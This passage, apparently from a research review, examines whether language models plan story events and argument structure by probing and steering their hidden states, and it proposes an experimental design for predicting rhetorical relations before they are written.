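The two main text-only baselines use an embedding model from Google. One turns the whole story so far into a single vector, and the other averages the vectors of chunks that end where events end. A weaker baseline uses only the number of sentences and tokens the language model has written. The table gives average precision for the next event, averaged over the three labels.

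| Model | Base rate | Length so far | Whole text | Averaged chunks | Last three sentences | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | .472 | .541 | .572 | .611 | .622 | .701 |
| Qwen | .430 | .520 | .575 | .602 | .609 | .643 |
| Gemma | .473 | .590 | .673 | .660 | .653 | .754 |
| Mistral | .466 | .513 | .575 | .567 | .590 | .656 |

Hidden states beat the better of the two main baselines by .090 for OLMo, .041 for Qwen, and .081 for both Gemma and Mistral. For all except Gemma, a predictor that used only the last three sentences did better than either main baseline. Hidden states beat that predictor by smaller margins of .079 for OLMo, .034 for Qwen, and .066 for Mistral.

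Length alone provides about 25 to 42 per cent of the hidden states' gain over the base rate. Some kinds of event are evidently more common at certain points in the models' stories, and a probe can exploit this pattern without any information about the particular story.

The types of later events remained predictable above the base rate for at least four events ahead in every model, and for nine in Gemma. But from the second event onwards, hidden states never significantly outperformed both main baselines, and at the fourth event the better baseline was slightly ahead in three of the four models. A text-only predictor can do better because the state at one token does not necessarily gather everything relevant from earlier states, whereas an embedding model is designed to summarise a whole passage.

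The long-range predictions may also depend more on a story's theme than on the order of its events. A story about a family feud will contain many Social events. A probe that detected the feud would beat the average rate for all stories at every horizon, even if it could not tell which event came next. Jung and colleagues rank positions from all the test stories together, so their scores include such differences between stories. Ranking only positions within the same story would remove the effect of these differences.

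The advantage at the next event may arise because the model is already preparing words that reveal the event's type. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, demonstrate a similar effect in written reasoning. They probed a small Qwen model just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate answer. One probe identified that candidate 97 per cent of the time, but another, for the model's final answer, was right only 22 per cent of the time, close to chance. However, the final answer was easier to read in another Qwen model with a different task and probe.

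If Marren's quarrel begins in the next sentence with "Her brother", a probe might predict a Social event by detecting the upcoming word "brother". This is less likely when several sentences of description come before the quarrel. Separate scores for short and long gaps would show how much of the advantage depends on words that are about to appear.

Even a perfect probe could not score 1 on this test, because the models generate words partly at random. If a Social event would follow the discovery of the key in 60 per cent of a model's possible continuations, the best forecast for a Social event is .6, whichever continuation the model writes. Jung and colleagues note that a single continuation cannot show how a model represents the alternatives.

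### Steering a story towards social events

Jung and colleagues then used their probe for an upcoming Social event to change OLMo's stories. They took the direction in the hidden state that raises the probe's output and added or subtracted a multiple of it at one layer. They did this at the last token of the request and at every token of the story. They generated 100 stories for each condition, and GPT-6 Sol labelled them without access to the steering condition.

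| Strength | Away from Social | No steering | Random direction | Towards Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15% | 39% | 33% | 57% |
| 32 | 8% | 41% | 33% | 67% |

The table gives the average share of Social events in a story. The unit of intervention strength is the ordinary variation of OLMo's states along the direction. Smaller interventions had weaker effects. Adding a random direction also lowered the share, so some of the drop may come from disturbing the model in general, but such disturbance cannot explain the rise.

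At strength 16, steering towards Social raised the number of Social events from 3.6 to 4.6 per story, so their share did not grow only because the stories had fewer other events. Steering also reduced the share of Internal events by 7 percentage points and the share of World-state events by 10. At strength 32, the writing got worse. Of the 100 stories steered towards Social, 8 had disruptive repetition and 7 had no recognisable main events.

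Gemma had the highest probe scores of the four models, but the same method failed on it. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, weak steering had no clear effect. At strength 8, the Social share fell in both steering directions, and GPT-6 Sol judged most of the stories incoherent. At strength 16, none of the steered stories contained a main event. The failure may be due to the choice of layer or the scaling of the intervention, so it does not show that Gemma does not use the information.

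OLMo's result shows that steering along a direction found by predicting events can change which events a model writes, but not that the state at the end of one event normally determines the next. Steering throughout a story could simply make OLMo write about relationships, as a different request might. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest testing the narrower claim by patching activations at a single position.

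### Knowing that a text is a story

A model might represent that it is writing a story without representing what will happen in it. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for components linked to the first kind of representation. They measured how story-like a passage is by averaging ratings of how prominent its characters are, how clear its sequence of events is and how vivid its world is.

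The researchers used 13,530 passages from 18 genres, including fairy tales, memoirs and legal contracts. In three models, they selected attention heads, neurons and features whose average activity was higher in passages rated as more story-like, then removed them in groups. Removing the features made each model worse at predicting text, especially in the more story-like passages. Removing the same number of random features had no such selective effect.

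The features also affected what the models wrote. Liu and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for stories and explanations on 90 topics. Removing the selected features from Gemma lowered its texts' ratings on the five-point scale by 1.86 points for characters and 1.40 for events. Removing random features lowered them by about 0.4. The results for Llama were similar. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama normally wrote about a cyclist who swerved to avoid a car and fell. Without the features most closely linked to characters, it wrote that "repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience".

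This is good evidence that the features influence genre, but not that they represent the order of events. A fairy tale differs from a contract in its pronouns, tense and sentence length as well as its plot, and the automatic descriptions of some selected features mention only punctuation. Liu and colleagues also could not cleanly separate the three aspects of a story. Removing the features most closely linked to characters damaged the sequence of events more than removing those most closely linked to events.

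One of their tests does involve how events fit together. Gemma and Llama were given the first four sentences of a story and had to choose between two endings. In English, removing the selected features lowered Gemma's accuracy by 9 percentage points more than removing random features did, and Llama's by 6 points more. On science questions, removing the selected features had no more effect than removing random ones. But the models had also become worse at predicting story-like text in general, which might be enough to make choosing an ending harder, even if none of the features represented a connection between two events.

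### When two passages conflict

Comparing two versions of the same story keeps the genre fixed. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) adapts and extends a set of such pairs from a psychology experiment on reading. In one pair, Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years in the first version and never worries about her diet in the second. Both versions later contain the sentence "Mary ordered a cheeseburger and fries", which conflicts only with the first.

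Across the 25 pairs, linear probes at the end of the cheeseburger sentence, or its equivalent in the other stories, distinguished the incoherent version from the coherent one with 80 to 96 per cent accuracy, depending on the model. That sentence is identical in both versions, so the model's state there must carry information about the earlier passage. This is still recognition, but of a connection between two passages rather than the genre or topic of one.

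By the end of the story, accuracy fell to between 60 and 82 per cent. A model could still retrieve the conflict from its earlier states through attention, so the drop does not show that it had lost the information.

The researchers also tested a third version, in which a friend has confused Mary with somebody else who is vegetarian, so the order is coherent. Probes trained to separate this version from the incoherent one scored only 41 to 64 per cent, where 50 is chance. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the original probes may have detected an unexpected event rather than a contradiction.

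That explanation is plausible but incomplete. If the cheeseburger were still unexpected in the third version, a probe should have separated that version from the ordinary coherent one, where nothing is surprising, but it could not do so, with accuracies of 43 to 54 per cent. Perhaps the explanation about the friend makes the order somewhat less surprising, so that the third version falls between the other two in how surprising it is. With so few stories, a probe could easily miss differences of that size.

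The probes were also better at detecting events that conflicted with a setting, such as rain in a desert, than actions that conflicted with a character's habits, such as Mary's vegetarianism. General knowledge about deserts could help with the first kind, but the information that Mary is a vegetarian comes only from the story. Human readers spent about the same time reading both kinds of sentence. Conflicts with a character's habits are more relevant to arguments, because a reason may support a claim only in light of something the writer said earlier.

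### From events to arguments

Several parts of Jung and colleagues' design would suit a study of arguments. The model writes the texts itself, the labels apply to any topic, and the text-only predictors stop at the same point in the text as the probe. Their results also suggest that those predictors would be hard for a probe to outperform.

For arguments, the nearest equivalent of an event type is the kind of statement each unit makes. The Webis research group publishes 300 newspaper editorials divided into 14,313 units of six types, such as assumption, anecdote and statistics. A probe could be trained to predict whether the next unit will be an anecdote or a statistic. However, *Patterns of Argumentation Strategies across Topics* (2017) analysed nearly 29,000 *New York Times* editorials and found several common patterns in the types of evidence they use. As with story length, a probe could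 score higher by learning the usual pattern.

Event types, like topics, don't show how two passages are related. In "The bridge collapsed. The mayor resigned", a Social event follows a World-state event, whether the collapse forced the mayor out or merely happened first. An RST annotation would mark the first case as a causal relation and the second as a Sequence.

Adding causal links between events would still leave out RST's presentational relations, such as Evidence, and parsers may not add the links reliably. *End-to-End Argument Mining over Varying Rhetorical Structures* (2024) describes cases where an RST parser missed the causal connection in a sequence of events that an argument relied on. The parser also often chose a nucleus that contradicted the direction of the argument.

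GUM has human labels instead, with about 2,900 relations in its fiction by 2024. Zeldes and colleagues observe that often only chronological order signals a Sequence. A probe can't use a connective to identify such relations, but it might still predict Sequence just because the text is a story. Annotating these texts with event types would show how much the event types reveal about the relations. However, people wrote the stories, so the labels would not reflect a model's own plans.

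Prediction horizons counted in events are harder to apply to arguments than to simple stories. Each event in a simple story follows the last one, but the next unit of an argument may support a claim made three paragraphs earlier, and that support may last for one sentence or twenty. A probe would have to predict which claim the coming passage attaches to, its rhetorical relation to that claim, and how long the passage is.

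Pairs like the two versions of Mary's story avoid some of this difficulty because one early difference changes the role of an identical later sentence. For example, an argument about a bridge could begin with the city having either plenty of money or almost none. "Repairs would cost two million" would be a reason to repair the bridge in the first version and a reason to close it in the second. A probe that read the model's state before that sentence would test anticipation, provided the opening had not already revealed the conclusion.

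## What a direct test would need

No published study appears to have predicted a text's annotated RST, PDTB or argument structure from a model's states before the model had read or written that text. Jung and colleagues come closest, but their labels describe events. Two older projects predicted upcoming relations, but they trained new models to do so instead of examining an existing one.

*Linguistic Versus Latent Relations for Modeling Coherent Flow in Paragraphs* (2019) ran an RST parser on each paragraph and trained a language model to predict the parser's labels together with the next word. Ji, Haffari and Eisenstein (2016), in *A Latent Variable Recurrent Neural Network for Discourse Relation Language Models*, designed a model that generates text in two steps. It first draws a PDTB relation *z<sub>t</sub>* using a summary **c**<sub>*t*−1</sub> of the previous sentence,

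$$p(z_t \mid \text{previous sentence}) = \mathrm{softmax}(U\mathbf{c}_{t-1} + \mathbf{b})$$

and then writes the next sentence with word probabilities that depend on the relation. The formula has the same form as a linear probe, but here the relation really does come first, so the model has a discourse plan one sentence long.

An ordinary language model samples only tokens, and the rhetorical relation follows from them. At the end of "The city should close the old bridge", the model's state can make an Evidence relation likely, but it can't contain the outcome of sampling that hasn't happened yet. A direct test therefore has to measure how likely the state makes each relation and check whether changing the state changes what the model writes next.

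### What to predict, and where

An annotated tree supplies a label for every boundary between two units. In a binary tree, each join has a left part and a right part, and exactly one boundary lies between them. The label for that boundary is the join's relation, along with which part is the nucleus and how many units the right part covers. The four-unit bridge text gives these targets:

| The probe reads the state after | Relation | Upcoming span | Its length | It attaches to |
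|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, the call for closure | Evidence | Satellite | 3 units | Unit 1 |
| Unit 2, the cracked supports | Evidence | Satellite | 1 unit | Unit 2 |
| Unit 3, the inspection | List | Nucleus, like the span before it | 1 unit | Units 2–3 |

The length of the first upcoming span is the hardest target to predict at the end of unit 1, because it depends on a sentence three units ahead. It also depends on how the annotator draws the tree. If an annotator attached the unit about the tunnel separately, the span would have a length of 2, though the relation would still be Evidence. The length score therefore needs its own estimate of annotator agreement.

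The probe has to read the state before any word of the upcoming span, since a connective such as "because" reveals the relation. Punctuation can also provide information about the relation. At "bridge", the model may still continue the sentence with "because" or "although", but a full stop makes that much less likely. It would be best to read the state at both "bridge" and the full stop, and report the results separately.

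Sometimes only later text shows that a unit has ended. The experimenter can still avoid contaminating the test by saving the model's state at every possible boundary as the model writes and choosing afterwards which ones to use, as Jung and colleagues did.

### Reasons that come before their claim

The most informative cases may be satellites that precede their nucleus, as in the reversed bridge argument, which gives all its reasons before the call for closure. When the model finishes the sentence about the cracks, the claim that makes it Evidence has not yet appeared. The sentence could still lead to a call for closure, a request for repair money or a story about the barge that hit the bridge.

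If the state already contains the claim at that point, the claim may have influenced which reasons the model chose. To test for this, the experimenter needs one more label at each boundary, recording whether the text so far contains a satellite whose nucleus is still to come and, if so, how far ahead the nucleus is. After the sentence about the cracks, the label is "yes", with two units in between.

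Some openings lead readers to expect something later in the text. Cristea and Webber, in *Expectations in Incremental Discourse Processing*, give "on the one hand", "suppose" and clauses that begin with "although" as examples. In a Romanian text of 382 units, they found 39 that raised such expectations. In 11 of these cases, 1 to 16 other units separated the opening from the expected unit.

Such cases have a long horizon, but readers already expect a contrast after "on the one hand", so a probe could add information only about when the contrast will come or what it will contain. Cristea and Webber also found 53 cases of "on the other hand" without an earlier cue. A probe that predicted those contrasts from the model's state just before "on the other hand" would be more interesting.

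### Whose next relation?

Let *X* be everything the model has processed so far, **h** its state at the boundary, and *Y* the next relation. The model computes **h** from *X*, so in terms of mutual information,

$$I(Y;\mathbf{h}) \le I(Y;X)$$

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this inequality to BERT in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* and concluded that researchers would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model's representations. But real probes are imperfect. In six of the eleven languages they tested, BERT's states seemed to contain less information about parts of speech than word vectors that ignore context. This is impossible in theory because each state also determines its word, and they attributed the result to the difficulty of learning from limited data.

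*X* has to include the user's request, any system message and any reasoning the model wrote before its answer. Suppose half the requests ask for a one-sided essay and half for a balanced one. If the text-only baseline receives only the essay, the probe could outperform it just because the model's state reflects the request.

The inequality holds for both human and machine writing, but a probe tested on treebank documents measures only how well the model's state predicts another author's choices. Treebank text can still help if the experimenter has the model continue it. Suppose the journalist followed the call for closure with reasons, but the model, given the same opening, produces a concession in 70 of 100 continuations. A probe that outputs Concession then matches the model's most frequent continuation but not the journalist's text. Scoring the same probe against both targets would show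 which it predicts better. A probe trained on treebank labels may just predict what journalists do, so it would be worth training another on the model's own continuations.

### Many continuations from one opening

A single continuation is a poor target because the model might have written something else. The experimenter can instead stop the model at the end of unit 1, generate many continuations and label the first relation in each. If 60 out of 100 continuations give evidence, 25 concede something and 15 elaborate, a good probe should give these relations probabilities of about .60, .25 and .15.

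Accuracy alone would not show whether it does. A probe that gives Evidence a probability of .95 makes the same guess as one that gives it .60, so both would be right 60 per cent of the time. Log loss, which penalises a probe for giving a low probability to what happens, would favour the .60 probe. The lowest possible average loss for this opening is the entropy of the three shares, 1.35 bits, because the remaining uncertainty is chance.

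The number of continuations sampled from each opening affects how precise the results are. Ma and Rui drew 20 samples for each pair of prompts in their study of rhyme. With 20 continuations, a measured share of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, while with 100 it is about 10. A study also needs many openings, because continuations of the same opening are not independent tests of the probe. Using 500 openings with 100 continuations each would produce 50,000 texts to label.

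A parser or another language model would have to label most of the continuations, with people checking a sample. The simplest target requires only one label per continuation, which is easier than parsing a whole essay. Sediqin and Argamon report F1 scores of .846 for nuclearity and .788 for relations when their system receives a pair of units, though accuracy on machine-written arguments could be lower.

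Resampling is informative even without a probe. If the model has already settled on giving evidence, nearly all its continuations should do so, even if they begin with different words and give different reasons. If the relations vary about as much as they do across essays in general, the model hasn't settled on one. The experimenter can then resample from a few words later. If 60 per cent of continuations from the end of unit 1 give evidence, and 97 per cent do once the next sentence has begun with "Its supports", much of the choice depended on those two words.

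A narrow spread alone does not establish a discourse plan, because grammar or habit could make evidence almost certain. The experimenter also needs to know whether the state contains anything beyond what grammar and habit predict.

### Simple explanations for a good score

Relation frequencies differ depending on whether a connective is present. *Improving Implicit Discourse Relation Classification by Modeling Inter-dependencies of Discourse Units* (Dai and Huang, 2018) reports PDTB figures in which the broad class Expansion covers 54 per cent of implicit relations but 32 per cent of those with a connective. Comparison covers 15 and 29 per cent respectively. A probe that detected only whether a connective was coming could therefore improve its guesses about the relation, so relations with and without connectives need separate scores.

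Some relations also tend to follow others. For example, Dai and Huang note that a temporal relation is likely to follow another temporal one. A probe could therefore detect the previous relation, which the model has already read, and use it to predict the next. To rule this out, one baseline should be given the labels of all earlier relations. These should include relations from previous paragraphs, because 44 per cent of the paragraphs in Dai and Huang's data have only two units and therefore no earlier relation.

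Genre and position could have similar effects. If essays usually open with a claim and then support it, a probe that detects the start of an essay will often be right. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) checks for position effects by training a second probe on shuffled labels. It shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, so each position keeps its usual success rate but the individual labels become random. All 50 of the study's main probes did better than their shuffled counterparts, so they had not learned position alone. The same check would work for arguments if one shuffled the relations among boundaries with the same genre and position.

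Random labels can also reveal how much a probe is able to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such a control task only by memorising words. They call the difference between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity:

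| Probe for parts of speech | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The network is 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but it is also much better at memorising, which could easily explain the gain. For the bridge test, one could assign each main verb a random relation, so that the correct label after any unit whose main verb is "close" might always be Condition. A probe that did nearly as well on this task as on the real one would be a bad choice for the study.

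Pimentel and colleagues object that memorisation is part of knowing a language, and that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of the information available. Accuracy on the control task also depends on the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that it dropped substantially when the states came from a model with random weights. Running the real task on an untrained model is another useful check, as it was for the trees extracted from BERT.

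When text is resampled, all continuations of one opening share the same model state, because the model computed it before they diverged. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, a probe can memorise the state and seem to predict what comes next. All openings from the same document therefore have to be in the same set, and essays that answer the same request should also stay together.

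### Adding the state to the best baseline

Even with these precautions, comparing the probe's score with a baseline's can be misleading. The baseline might use the word "should" to predict that evidence is likely to follow, while the state indicates the less common cases in which a concession follows. The probe could score worse than the baseline even though the state contains information the baseline lacks.

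Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, address this by training two probes. One receives only the baseline's information *B*, and the other receives *B* and the state together. The state's contribution is the difference in their losses,

$$\text{gain} = L(Y \mid B) - L(Y \mid B, \mathbf{h})$$

where *L* is the lowest average log loss that the chosen kind of probe can achieve with those inputs. The method changed their view of RoBERTa, where information about parts of speech had seemed to fade in the upper layers. Only the part that was available from the word itself had faded, while the part that came from context remained.

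The gain can be positive without violating the inequality, because it measures only the information a limited probe can use. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to encryption. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, but only the original is useful to someone without the key.

For a test of discourse plans, *B* should contain a strong representation of the text, the earlier relations, the genre and the position, along with the model's next-token probabilities. If the state adds nothing to those probabilities, the probe may have found only that "Because" or "However" is about to appear.

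To help separate planning from ordinary forecasting, the experimenter can also give the same text to a different language model and predict the next relation from that model's state. If that state predicts the relation just as well, the prediction doesn't depend on access to the model writing the text. If the writing model's own state predicts it better, that state contains something more specific to the writing model, although this could be a habit of style rather than a plan.

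This example of how the comparison might turn out uses invented numbers. The test set has 500 openings, each with one continuation to predict. Another 100 continuations of each opening provide an estimate of the best possible score.

| Predictor | Correct |
|---|---|
| The most common relation overall | 40% |
| Hidden state alone | 54% |
| Combined baseline *B* | 52% |
| *B* and another model's state | 54% |
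| *B* and the writer's own state | 58% |
| The most common relation in the 100 further continuations | 64% |

The hidden state alone is 14 points better than always guessing the most common relation, but the combined baseline is already 12 points better. Adding the writer's state to that baseline is a more relevant test. It raises accuracy from 52 to 58 per cent, half the distance to the 64 per cent that resampling suggests is achievable. Another model's state provides 2 of those 6 points, so the other 4 depend on having the writer's own.

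Even 500 openings give only a rough estimate. If exactly one of two predictors is right on 15 per cent of the openings, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. The 6-point gain is then clearly above zero, but the 4-point advantage over another model's state is only just above zero. If human annotators supplied the labels, the experimenter would also have to allow for disagreements among them.

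### Removing or changing the prediction

A positive gain would show that the state contains usable information about the next relation. To find out whether the model uses that information, the experimenter has to change the state before the next span begins.

A common method is to delete the direction that the probe reads and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this is not enough. Jiang deleted the probe's direction from several small models and trained a new probe on the altered states. The new probe was as accurate as the original (.988 compared with .987 in one case) because the information was also present in other directions. If a state records "evidence comes next" in two places and the experimenter deletes one, the model may keep using the other. The model may also fail because it relied on the deleted copy, even though the information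 is still there.

A better method is to train a probe, delete its direction, train another, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. The experimenter then deletes all these directions while the model runs, and compares the damage with that from deleting as many random directions. In Jiang's tests on two pretrained models, deleting the probes' directions removed 71 and 89 per cent of the models' relative accuracy, while deleting random directions removed less than 3 per cent. Deletion did the most damage at a different layer from the one where a probe worked best, so an experimenter should not choose the layer by the probe's score alone.

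These models performed simple tasks, such as tracking the depth of nested brackets, and deletion may be less conclusive for discourse. The method removes only information that a linear probe can detect, and the model can recompute the prediction from the other words of unit 1, which remain available through attention. If deletion has no effect, this shows only that the model does not need that copy of the prediction.

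If the model uses the information, deleting it should make the model's choices less specific to the opening. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of continuations gave evidence. If evidence follows 40 per cent of claims overall, the deletion should lower that share towards 40 per cent, and raise the share for openings where evidence was unusually rare.

Changing the prediction is a more direct test. The experimenter alters the state at the end of unit 1 so that the probe predicts Concession instead of Evidence, then lets the model write without further changes. Jung and colleagues, by contrast, steered throughout the story. They used the same random seeds with and without steering, which is worth copying because it reduces chance differences.

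The relation should change while the topic and quality of the writing stay the same. To ensure this, the experimenter can force every continuation to begin with the same words. After "Its supports", for example, the unaltered model might write "are cracked", and the altered one "may last another decade, but the deck is failing". Both continuations describe the condition of the bridge and neither opens with a connective, but only the second begins by conceding a point. Annotators should label the relations without knowing which texts come from the altered model. Changes of the same size in random directions should have much less effect, and the experimenter can use another language model to check whether the altered text is less fluent.

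An experimenter can use the reversed argument to test whether the model prepares for its claim. The experimenter asks for the reasons first and, before the model writes any, changes the predicted claim from closing the bridge to repairing it. The cracked supports are a good reason for either claim, so they might remain. The tunnel is a reason to close the bridge, so it should appear less often. If it does, and the model then calls for repairs, the upcoming claim has influenced the text before it. The experimenter would still have to make sure that the change did not simply make the model write about repairs from the start.

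### How to read the results

The best evidence for a discourse plan would be a gain over the combined baseline on the model's own text, together with an intervention at the end of unit 1 that changes the relation even when the next words are fixed. The gain should also hold for relations without a connective. If the state predicts and affects only the next relation, the plan may be no longer than a sentence, but it extends further if the state also determines whether one reason or two will follow. A successful result with the reversed argument, where the evidence comes before the claim, would be the most convincing, because a model that only continues from its last sentence would not be expected to produce evidence for a claim it has yet to make.

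Evidence against a plan is harder to obtain because a probe can fail for many reasons. The experimenter first needs a case where the structure is certain to be available to the model, such as a prompt that asks for two reasons followed by a concession. If the probe and the intervention work there but find nothing when the model writes freely, that is some evidence against a plan. This check is imperfect because a model can look back at the request when it needs the structure, just as most of Ma and Rui's models kept going back to the rhyming word. The experimenter should therefore test the states at the request as well as at the end of the claim.

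Widely varying continuations would be more direct evidence against a plan for that relation. If the model is as likely to continue with a concession as with evidence after the same claim, it has not planned either. It could still have planned something else, such as its final recommendation, so the experimenter should compare the continuations on that too.

Several results would not settle whether a model has a discourse plan. A high score on newspaper articles could come from predicting what journalists will write, and a high score after "because" requires no prediction, since the word already signals the relation. Scoring 14 points above a baseline that always guesses the most common relation would also be inconclusive without a comparison to the text-only baseline. Deleting a single direction is inconclusive, whether or not the model's writing changes, unless a new probe confirms that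 the information is gone. If an intervention makes the model write "However" but the next sentence still supports the claim, the intervention has changed the connective but not the argument.
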